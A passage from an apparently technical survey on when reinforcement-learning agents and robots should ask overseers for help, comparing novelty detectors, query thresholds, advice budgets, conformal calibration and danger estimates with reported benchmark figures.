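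The method can also flag parts of the old world that the agent has rarely visited. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed a small map from left to right, so it had no reason to look at the back of a door. They then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the fake goal as truly novel. The method flagged the back of the door as well, and its accuracy was 0.49. After the agent trained from both sides, accuracy was 0.91. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider the flag on the door technically correct, but not always what a designer intends. The flag may well be useful for an agent that can ask for guidance, because its policy has had little practice there.

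An agent that relies on prediction error always gets its warning one step after the action. That is soon enough if the first surprise is harmless and the agent can pause before its next move. In "Heaven or Hell", the agent would detect the error only after going through the door. Disagreement depends only on the state and the proposed action, so the agent can check it before acting.

### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

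All these scores depend on a representation, which may give little weight to a change that matters. Suppose a warning light covers nine pixels of an 84 by 84 image and turns from black to white. Averaged over all pixels, the change is 0.13% of the full range. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 5% of the full range, the average change is almost 40 times as large. A score based on average pixel change would therefore rate the cloud as much more unfamiliar than the warning light.

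Zollicoffer and colleagues saw something similar when they compared predicted and reconstructed images pixel by pixel. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a version of the Atari game Kangaroo with altered floors, the pixel comparison had an AUROC of 0.281, worse than chance, while the KL score had an AUROC of 0.787.

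A learned representation can also leave out important details because the agent was trained to generalize. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a conflict between generalization and detection. Engineers often make an agent more robust by training it to ignore what is irrelevant to its task, such as the landscape beside a motorway, but the agent may then ignore signs of a forest fire too. A novelty score that uses the policy's internal representation can't recover information the policy has learned to discard. Müller and colleagues favor an agent that copes sensibly with new conditions and still reports them. They leave open whether training for generalization makes detection worse.

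The opposite problem arises when something harmless stays unpredictable. Savinov and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a bonus for surprise in a maze with a television and a remote control. The agent stays and changes channels because it can never predict the next picture. In their experiments, an agent trained this way kept firing in mazes where it was supposed to look for a goal, since each shot produced a new picture. An agent that asks for guidance whenever it is surprised would keep asking its overseer about the television.

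The choice of score can reduce this problem. If an outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however much data the agent has. But three models that have all learned to predict 0.5 have a disagreement of 0. Under the reachability score, the television also does not count as unfamiliar, because every channel is one step from the last. Disagreement may still stay high if the input itself is random, because each screen of static is a new image and the models may make different predictions for it.

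### Unfamiliar observations and changed dynamics

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes (a smudge on a camera), from semantic anomalies, which change how the world responds (a change in gravity). Haider and colleagues reserve the term out-of-distribution for changes in the world's dynamics, and expect a detector not to flag changes so minor that the policy works as before. An agent with such a detector would not ask its overseer about harmless changes, such as a slightly larger cube.

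Changed dynamics are harder to detect in time to ask for guidance. A road with invisible ice looks like a familiar road, so density, distance and one-class scores all stay low. Disagreement among the models stays low too, because they all predict ordinary grip. The difference shows only when the agent brakes or steers, so no score computed from the state alone can warn the agent beforehand. It would need another source of information, such as a thermometer or a weather report.

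A single action may not be enough either. If a joint is slowly wearing out, each prediction is only slightly wrong. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small errors over time:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t is the latest error, ν the normal average and k a margin. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the errors rise to a steady 2. The sum grows by 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 5 on the eleventh step. A single error of 2 adds 0.5, which the next normal step cancels. The method can therefore filter out brief noise and still catch a slow fault, but the agent acts without advice while the sum grows.

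### What the detection benchmarks found

To test a novelty score, researchers usually fit it to normal runs of a trained policy, introduce a change partway through an episode, and record how the score responds. Danesh and Fern did this in seven simulated control tasks, with 10,000 normal runs per task and 1,000 abnormal runs for each of eight faults. Four faults affected the sensors, such as noise or a sensor stuck at zero, and four affected the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. They left out changes that made the agent fail at once because they wanted to detect trouble before a disaster.

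Changed dynamics were harder to detect than sensor faults in every task. Averaged over four prediction models, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. An ensemble of five models scored about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than a single model when predicting one step ahead. In a simulated two-link pendulum, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when the researchers replaced the model's memory with a fixed window of recent observations. Predicting further ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, but predicting 20 steps ahead delays any alarm by at least 20 steps.

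According to Nasvytis and colleagues, the ensemble by Haider and colleagues beat the other detectors in almost all of Haider's tests with changed dynamics and tied with Danesh and Fern's best method on the faults Danesh and Fern used. Earlier tests had mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next, but a smudged lens repeats the same error. Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with independent noise, then made each step's noise depend on earlier noise. When the noise affected observations, the ensemble's average AUROC was 0.59, barely above chance.

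Nasvytis and colleagues' own method, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten steps, such as peaks and correlations, and measures how easily these can be separated from normal ones. It averaged about 0.83 on the same tests. But its window takes time to fill, and it was slower to detect severe changes to the cart-and-pole task, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. DEXTER took 50 to 200 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the prediction ensemble took 1 to 3. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both.

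False alarms lead to needless queries. Danesh and Fern's detectors raised them on roughly 7% to 20% of normal steps, so an agent using one would interrupt its overseer about 70 to 200 times in 1,000 uneventful steps. They say that practical use would need a rate orders of magnitude lower. Zollicoffer and colleagues came closer with their KL method, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% across Atari games and simulated robots, compared with about 30% for Danesh and Fern's older detector.

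The KL method was also often fast. It reacted almost immediately when cars became invisible in the Atari game Freeway. It took about 53 steps to detect a missing arm in a boxing game and 113 steps to detect heavier damping on a four-legged robot, where its AUROC was 0.507. A low average false-alarm rate is evidently a poor guide to how a detector handles any particular change.

In results from July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared more types of score under the same conditions. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of the moon lander and tested each on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault. The faults began at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps, so a detector that never raised an alarm had a delay of 334 steps. They compared abnormal scores only with normal scores from the same point in an episode.

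| Detector | Mean AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, closest draw | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
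| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Matching by time made a large difference. Without it, the detector based on diverging trajectories had an AUROC of 0.901, because its score rises late in an episode even when nothing is wrong. An agent using this detector would have asked for guidance more often as the episode went on, regardless of what it encountered.

No detector was best for every fault. Sensor noise, missing readings and scrambled readings were easy to detect, with a best AUROC above 0.99. The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine. The best detector for that fault reached an AUROC of 0.636 and never raised an alarm. When Mittag and colleagues scaled the lander's motion by increasing amounts, the AUROC of the prediction-error detector rose from 0.608 for the mildest change to 0.927 for the strongest. A mild change may also do less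 harm, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the policy could still work.

Mittag and colleagues present these numbers as a demonstration in one environment, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. All the tests also use faults that researchers designed. Müller and colleagues object that noise and miscalibrated sensors are easy to anticipate, and that engineers can train an agent to withstand them. They prefer tests with events that belong to the setting, such as road workers or unknown traffic signs.

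The prediction-error detector, in the top row of the table, ranked abnormal steps above normal ones more reliably than any other detector, but it was the slowest to react. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs, and most abnormal scores stayed below that until late in the episode. A lower threshold would have raised the alarm sooner but caused more false alarms.

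## Thresholds, budgets and the cost of asking

Someone must choose a threshold before a novelty score can determine when an agent asks for guidance. Mittag and colleagues set theirs at the highest score from a set of normal runs, which held down false alarms but delayed most warnings. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed warning is and how disruptive a needless question is, which the novelty score doesn't measure.

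### The cost rule

An agent should ask when the harm it expects a query to prevent is greater than the cost of the query. Let p be the probability that the agent makes an error if it acts alone, H the harm from that error, r the share of such errors that the overseer prevents, and c the cost of one query. The agent should then ask when

p · r · H > c

Suppose the overseer, when asked, prevents 90% of errors. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 queries, the agent should ask whenever its chance of crashing is above about 0.11%. If the likely error is a scratch that is only as bad as five queries, the agent should ask only when the chance of a scratch is above about 22%.

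The rule amounts to a threshold on the novelty score if p rises with the score and r and H are the same everywhere. H usually varies widely, so a single threshold produces too many questions in the open field or too few at the cliff edge.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for an agent that pays for advice from a language model. The agent asks when

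Δ̂ − β ≥ c

where Δ̂ is the estimated gain in reward from asking and β is a margin for error in that estimate. The agent needs Δ̂ before it sees the answer, so it predicts which answers the adviser might give and what it would do after each one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the adviser recommends what the agent would have done anyway, and a 30% chance that it recommends something worth 0.2 more. Then Δ̂ is 0.06. With a margin of 0.02 and a price of 0.03, the agent asks. If every likely answer would leave its action unchanged, Δ̂ is zero, however novel the state.

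Shihab and colleagues subtract the margin β, so an agent that is unsure what advice is worth doesn't ask, which conserves its budget. Where an error is irreversible, a designer would want to add the margin instead, so that the agent asks unless it is confident that advice would make no difference.

### A hundred novel steps in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are novel. A cautious threshold catches 90 of the novel steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, for a total of 90 + 495 = 585 queries and 10 misses. A lax threshold catches 60 and raises false alarms on 1%, for a total of 60 + 99 = 159 queries and 40 misses.

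The cautious threshold makes 426 more queries and avoids 30 more misses, so it is better when avoiding one miss is worth more than about 14 queries (426/30). The same calculation shows when an agent should not use a threshold at all.

| Rule | Queries | Misses | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | less than 2.7 queries |
| Lax threshold | 159 | 40 | 2.7 to 14 queries |
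| Cautious threshold | 585 | 10 | 14 to 942 queries |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 0 | more than 942 queries |

If a miss is as bad as several thousand queries, as a fatal crash would be, neither threshold is good enough, and the agent should ask at every step until it has a better detector. But not every miss leads to an error. If one in five does, an error has to be worse than 71 queries for the cautious threshold to be the better choice.

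The break-even point also depends on how rare novelty is. With only 10 novel steps in 10,000, the cautious threshold still produces about 500 false alarms but avoids only three more misses than the lax one. Avoiding each of those misses takes about 134 extra queries, nearly ten times as many as before, even though the detector is just as accurate. A threshold tuned on a test set full of novel states will therefore seem to need far fewer queries per avoided miss than it does in ordinary use.

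### Fixed, percentile and moving thresholds

The simplest threshold is a number that the designer finds by experiment. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the agent asked for advice when the disagreement between its value estimates passed 0.11 in a gridworld and 0.1 in the Atari game Pong. These thresholds don't carry over to other tasks, because the size of the disagreement depends on the size of the rewards.

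Percentiles avoid this problem. A designer who sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs gets false alarms on about 5% of familiar steps, whatever the units, if later familiar steps resemble those runs. This method doesn't control how many novel states the agent fails to flag, because the calculation includes none.

Scores also drift while the agent is still learning. A threshold that suits the end of training is so low at the start that the agent asks almost constantly. A moving threshold can follow the drift. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one to avoid tuning a threshold for each environment. At each step the agent adds its latest distance score to a fixed-length queue, and once the queue is full, a percentile of its scores becomes the threshold.

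A moving percentile has a safety weakness because it makes the agent ask about states that are unusual compared with the last few hundred or thousand, and such states always exist. With a queue of 1,000 scores and a threshold at the 90th percentile, the agent asks on about 10% of steps even in a world it knows thoroughly. If thick fog then comes down and every score rises fivefold, the agent asks on each of the first 100 steps or so, as it should. Once foggy scores make up more than a tenth of the queue, the threshold rises into their range. After 200 foggy steps the agent asks on about half of them, and after 1,000 it is back to 10%, even if it has learned nothing about driving in fog. A threshold fixed at a percentile of scores from normal runs would keep it asking. A designer could combine the two by letting the threshold fall as the agent learns but never rise.

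### A fixed budget of advice

Instead of pricing each query, a designer can limit the total. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied an early version in which a trained agent teaches a beginner and the teacher decides when to speak. It could give advice 1,000 times in the game Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played episode, and 100 times in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They compared four ways to spend the budget:

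- Early advising gives advice at every step until the budget runs out.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters, which the teacher measures as the gap between its value estimates for the best and worst actions, I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its action, and uses advice only if the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess at what the student will do.

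When teacher and student in Pac-Man used the same learning method and the same description of the game, mistake correcting did better than importance advising, which did slightly better than early advising. The experiments used two descriptions of the game. With the one that let agents reach higher scores, early advising was no better than no advice, the best importance-based teacher spread its 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 episodes, and the best mistake-correcting teacher spread them over 100. I(s) is close to H in the cost rule, and the announced mistake is close to p. The results therefore support using both H and p, but only a teacher that watches all the time can measure them this way.

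Da Silva and colleagues object that importance advising requires the teacher to watch the student constantly and ignores what the student already knows. Their student monitors its own uncertainty and asks for advice when uncertainty is high and budget remains. They report better results than with importance advising, random advice or no advice, in both the gridworld and Pong. Ilhan and colleagues (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, used novelty as the trigger for asking. With an advice budget of 5,000 in a gridworld, every method except random asking did reasonably well. With 50,000, asking early and often became risky because the student used up the whole budget at once. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a third option to asking and acting alone, in which the student consults a model of the teacher built from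 earlier advice.

All of this work treats advice as a way to learn faster. When advice is a safety measure, a budget has a drawback, because each query leaves one fewer for later and help ends when the budget runs out. Suppose the agent in the base-rate example has a budget of 159 queries. With the lax threshold, the budget lasts for all 10,000 steps, and the agent catches 60 novel steps and misses 40. With the cautious threshold, the budget runs out after about 2,700 steps. By then the agent has caught about 24 novel steps, and it misses all the rest, so the total number of misses nearly doubles to about 76.

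### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that picks a threshold to meet a chosen failure rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model plans the robot's next move, rather than a policy from reinforcement learning, but the method needs only a score for each option. It works as follows:

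1. The researchers collect N scenarios, 400 in their case, and label the right option in each.
2. For each scenario, they compute 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
3. For a target failure rate ε, they take the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of these numbers and call it q̂.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a human to choose.

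With 400 scenarios and a target of 15% failures, q̂ is the 341st smallest number. Ren and colleagues aim for slightly fewer failures, to allow for an unlucky set of scenarios. Suppose q̂ is 0.9. The robot then keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.1. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

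Conformal calibration can meet a target success rate even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards options with certain letters, but 87% of its plans were correct against a target of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of cases to achieve this, whereas the better-suited PaLM-2L needed help in 67%. A robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, produced correct plans in 76% of trials and asked for help on 58% of steps. Without help, 41% of plans were correct. A plain threshold on cumulative confidence required questions on 72% of steps for the same success rate, so conformal calibration saved about a fifth of the questions. The robot still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

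The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400, which is doubtful when a state is unfamiliar. Even if that assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average success rate. If 1% of scenarios are novel and the robot fails in all of them, it can still meet an 85% target by succeeding in 86% of the others.

Shihab and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They used conformal prediction to set β, aiming for a margin that covers the error in Δ̂ at least 90% of the time. On fresh data, the margin covered the error 97% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time when the agent estimated that advice would help. The overall figure was high because the many easy cases outweighed the few that determined whether the agent asked. Separate calibration for the cases where the agent estimated that advice would help raised their coverage to 85%, but coverage in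 the worst subgroups stayed between roughly 30% and 43%.

### A driving agent that follows advice for several steps

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the worst outcomes it predicts for the action it is about to take. Each score has its own moving percentile threshold, and the agent asks for advice when either score exceeds its threshold.

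The second threshold is useful because the expert, CARLA's built-in traffic controller, has the position of every vehicle, including a car that the agent can't see at a blind corner.

Once the agent asks, it follows the expert for several steps, a period called commitment. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that one step of advice in the middle of a lane change teaches the agent little about lane changes. A cooldown follows, during which the agent may not ask. The researchers limited advice to a share of all training steps, then compared the trained agents at intersections they had not seen in training, with no expert available.

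| Advice during training | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps, then a five-step cooldown, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Same periods, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Same periods, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Same periods, 75% budget, early stopping | 72.1% | 59.3% |

One step of advice at a time gave no clear benefit, and with a budget of 75% the agent did worse than with no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, which early stopping largely corrected. Under that rule, the agent stops following the expert once the estimated probability that its own action is better exceeds a threshold, which falls with each step of commitment to the expert. The results come from three training runs per setting, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 percentage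 points, so the gains of 5 to 7 points are plausible but not certain.

These numbers measure how well the agent learned, not how many crashes the expert prevented along the way. The cooldown would be dangerous for an agent that asks for help to stay safe, because the agent must act alone for five steps however unfamiliar its surroundings become. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the cooldown would need an exception for very high scores.

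Abouelazm and colleagues also tested pausing without asking for guidance. After training, the agent braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. Success rose to 76.1% in dense traffic and 67.2% in the densest traffic, where stopping added 6.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.4 points from all the advice in training. Trials that ran out of time counted as failures, so the agent could not raise its success rate just by waiting to avoid crashes.

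### ASK: a language model as overseer

ASK (Adaptive Safety through Knowledge) brings in the overseer after training. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues tested it in *When to ASK* (2026) using FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. At each step, the method runs the agent's policy network 100 times with dropout and adds the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the sum passes a threshold, a language model receives a description of the nearby cells and the agent's intended move, and replies with its own move. Monteiro and colleagues used seven Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

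ASK did not help on new maps the same size as those in training, but with the two biggest models it made a large difference on smaller maps. The table gives the results for the biggest model. A reward of 1 means the agent reached the goal every time.

| Map (agent trained on 8 × 8) | Reward, agent alone | Reward with ASK | Steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 100% |
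| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 100% |

Monteiro and colleagues attribute ASK's gains to the selective combination of agent and language model, but the last column does not support the word "selective". Wherever ASK helped, it consulted the language model at every step, so a system without an uncertainty measure would have done the same. Where the agent asked on only some steps, the answers almost never changed its move and the reward stayed the same. Asking constantly may still have been the right response, since every state on a map of a new size is unfamiliar to this agent. But the experiment has no case in which asking some of the time was better than both always asking and never asking.

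The choice of overseer mattered more than the trigger. On the 4 × 4 map, the reward stayed at zero with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters but reached 0.37 with one of 1.5 billion. Monteiro and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each model. On maps of the original size, the best thresholds averaged 0.48 for the largest model and 1.08 for the 14-billion-parameter model. This follows from the cost rule, since a poor overseer lowers r and the agent then has to be much less sure of itself before asking is worthwhile.

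### Does it matter when the agent asks?

Shihab and colleagues tested their cost rule against an uncertainty trigger like the one in ASK, in two simple navigation tasks from the BabyAI test suite. The advisers were again small Qwen models. The figures here are for the smallest model, over 60 episodes and averaged across 20 runs. In the first task, an agent that never asked had an average reward of 0.093. Asking at every step took about 3,400 queries and lowered the reward to 0.056, because the adviser was often wrong and overrode a policy that was improving. The uncertainty trigger used 557 queries and reached 0.087, no better than never asking, while the cost rule used 75 queries and reached 0.122.

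Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the queries mattered, by giving two simpler agents the same number of queries as their own. One asked at random times and the other as early as possible. The cost rule beat random asking in only one of four comparisons, and it never beat early asking by more than chance would explain. They conclude that the benefit came from asking a sensible number of times rather than from the timing. In the second task, advice brought no measurable benefit, and the agent still asked about 60 times.

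Raising the query penalty did at least reduce the number of questions. In the first task, the agent asked about four times per episode with no penalty, about once every two episodes with a penalty of 0.01, and never with a penalty of 0.05.

It is hard to do better than asking early when an agent is new to an environment that doesn't change, because everything is unfamiliar at the start. Asking early would be a poor rule for an agent whose surroundings change later. Shihab and colleagues tried to test this by moving the goal partway through, but the agents had used nearly all their queries before it moved, so the test was inconclusive.

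### What asking does to the overseer

The cost rule assumes that every query has the same cost and every answer the same quality, but people get tired, take time to reply and fall into habits. None of the experiments in this section measured these effects. Most used a program as the overseer, and Ren and colleagues assumed a human who always answers faithfully. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that human supervision does not scale to long training and that people intervene inconsistently, but they give no figures. One can still calculate how large each effect would have to be to change the choice of threshold.

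Fatigue lowers r as the number of queries grows. In the base-rate example, suppose an overseer who receives 159 queries gives good answers to 95% of those about novel steps. The agent with the lax threshold then gets good advice on 57 novel steps. The agent with the cautious threshold asks about 90, so it does better only if more than 63% of those answers are good. If answering 585 queries lowers the share of good answers below that, the cautious agent asks more often and is also less safe, which a designer who assumes a constant r would not predict.

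Delay adds to the cost of each query and can cause harm of its own. At ten seconds per answer, 585 queries take about 98 minutes and 159 take about 27. In those ten seconds a car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres. The agent therefore needs a safe way to wait, and the rule needs another term:

p · r · H > c + w

where w is the expected harm while the agent waits. Braking at the edge of an intersection makes w small. On a motorway, stopping may be more dangerous than the unfamiliar object that prompted the question.

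Habitual approval is the hardest of the three to detect. With the cautious threshold, 85% of queries are false alarms in familiar states, where the agent's own choice is usually fine. An overseer who approved everything without looking would therefore be right most of the time, but r would be zero for the novel steps. The lax threshold reduces the share of false alarms only to 62%, and with ten novel steps instead of a hundred, the share is 94% even at the lax threshold.

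An overseer who rarely overrules the agent may be checking carefully and finding nothing wrong, or may not be checking at all. In FrozenLake, for example, ASK consulted its smallest language model on 59% of steps on the 8 × 8 maps. The model changed the agent's move about 0.1% of the time, and the reward was the same as without it. To test whether an overseer is checking, a designer could occasionally submit a move that is known to be bad and count how often the overseer approves it, which would take a few more queries.

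## Telling danger apart from novelty

A better novelty detector would reduce the false alarms that wear an overseer down, but the agent would still ask needless questions about states that are new but harmless. A household robot might ask about new wallpaper in a hall, though it can walk down the hall as easily as before. Failing to ask in a familiar but dangerous state is a worse error. The robot may have passed the top of the stairs a thousand times, but one bad step there could still make it fall.

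| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The agent acts alone, which is right (the usual hall) | The agent acts alone and gets no advice (the top of the stairs) |
| Unfamiliar | The agent asks needlessly (new wallpaper) | The agent asks in time (its first staircase) |

A rule based only on novelty is right when a familiar state is safe or an unfamiliar one is dangerous. It treats familiarity as a sign of competence, which is reasonable if the agent has learned what to do in its familiar states. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, object that novelty doesn't indicate how precisely a robot has to act. Their examples are "bottlenecks", such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which a robot may know well and still get wrong. An agent can also miss an important change in a familiar scene, as the CoinRun agent did when it overlooked a moved coin.

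In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted robot runs into the same four groups. They changed block sizes, rope positions and other details in five tasks, then recorded whether the robot still succeeded. One detector measured how far the robot's camera images were from clusters of familiar images. It correctly passed only 24% of successful runs, so a robot using it would have asked for help in about three-quarters of the runs that needed none.

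### What a danger estimate misses

An agent has to learn from experience which states are dangerous, so estimating danger directly, the obvious remedy, is least reliable where the agent has no experience. For example, a robot that has never seen stairs has no reason to rate them as dangerous.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how a learned danger estimate can miss an unfamiliar danger. They trained a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent can try out actions, on images of a car that had to avoid two forbidden areas. The training data lacked examples of the car entering one of them. In the model's simulation, a car driving into that area jumped to a safe spot outside it. A danger estimate learned inside this simulator would therefore rate the route as safe.

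Their solution treats strong disagreement within an ensemble as if it were a failure. The safety margin of a state is

margin = min( ℓ, κ(ε − u) )

where ℓ is negative in states the model recognizes as failures, u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if either signal indicates trouble. A safety filter then checks each proposed action and replaces it if the action would lead towards a negative margin.

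Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran it from 1,000 starting positions.

| Signal used by the filter | Runs that failed | Safe successes | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Known danger only | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only | 28% | 71% | 14% |
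| Both | 20% | 72% | 38% |

The remaining runs timed out. Using both signals lowered the failure rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for known danger alone and 13 for unfamiliarity alone, so the two evidently catch different failures. But interventions also rose sharply. In each intervention, the robot replaced its action with a safer one. If it asked for guidance each time instead, it would ask on more than a third of its steps.

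In another test, Seo and colleagues gave a simulated car 1,000 safe drives and no examples of failure. Using unfamiliarity alone, the filter separated safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 94%. A method that needs examples of accidents could not have learned to do this from the same data. However, the researchers had made the forbidden area exactly the part of the map that the data left out. If the data had also left out harmless areas, the filter would probably have avoided those too.

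### Asking when a state is novel or success looks unlikely

ThriftyDAgger was an early attempt to cover both dangerous cells of the table. It is a method for imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy human demonstrations instead of maximizing a reward. The robot hands control to a human when

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

Novelty is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies about what to do in state s. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot will not complete its task after taking action a:

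Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a), with Q(s, a) = E[ γᵏ ]

Here k is the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the robot never gets there, γᵏ counts as 0. The discount makes the risk score depend partly on the robot's distance from its goal. With γ at 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 20 steps has a risk of 0.18, and one certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63.

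Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near states it was trained on, so novelty alone is enough to trigger a request. The user sets a budget instead of setting the novelty and risk thresholds directly. For a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores from states the robot has visited. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median.

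In tests of the method, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every robot started with 30 demonstrations. After training, each attempted the task 100 times alone and 20 times with a human available.

| What triggered help | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
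| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| A human watching the robot | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

The combined rule did best, but the robot that used it also received more than five times as much teaching as the one that asked for help only in unfamiliar states. Some of the improvement from 49 to 73 probably came from the additional teaching.

Surprisingly, novelty was the more useful trigger for requesting help, even in a task chosen for its bottlenecks. Having a human available raised the novelty-only robot's success rate from 49% to 90%, but the risk-only robot's only from 49% to 60%. With 20 trials each, chance could explain the difference between 18 and 20 successes, but not between 12 and 20. Part of the reason is that the risk-only robot seldom asked for help, averaging 0.3 requests per successful run compared with 1.4 for the novelty-only robot.

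During training with both signals, the human took over on nearly 2% of steps, although the nominal budget was 1%. Novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

Hoque and colleagues also measured the burden on people. Ten participants looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, they handled 7.9 requests on average, completed 9.2 robot tasks and found 33 pairs of cards. With the best earlier method, which triggered a request when the robot's action was predicted to differ from the human's, they handled 10 requests, completed 5.1 tasks and found about 21 pairs. Better requests helped both the robots and the people, at least over a short session.

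### Learning which states are irreversible

In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent learns to tell whether it can still get back to where it started, which is a narrower question than whether it will succeed. The danger it looks for is close to what the theoretical papers call a catastrophe, except that a human can undo it with a reset.

The agent needs examples of reversible and irreversible states, and a human has to label them. The human can label a run with few judgements, because every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible. Each run therefore has at most one turning point, which the human can find by binary search. In a run of 500 steps, the human first judges the state at step 250, then the one at step 125 or 375, and so on, labelling the whole run with about nine judgements.

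In a maze with trenches the agent could not leave, about 3,260 judgements were enough to label 200,000 steps, whereas two older safe-learning methods needed a label for every step.

A classifier learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a state is reversible. The agent uses it in two ways. First, it gives any action that leads to an irreversible state the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

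where R_min is the lowest reward in the environment and ε is a small penalty. This is what the agent would get if it received slightly less than the worst reward forever, so any action that keeps it out of trouble looks better. Second, the agent asks for a reset when the estimated probability falls below 0.5.

The agent rarely asked for help. It needed about 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. A simulated running robot, which could get stuck on its back, needed about 750. These are good results for a laboratory where someone can pick up the mug. But most resets presumably came after the agent dropped an object, so it would have made dozens of irreversible errors while learning to avoid them.

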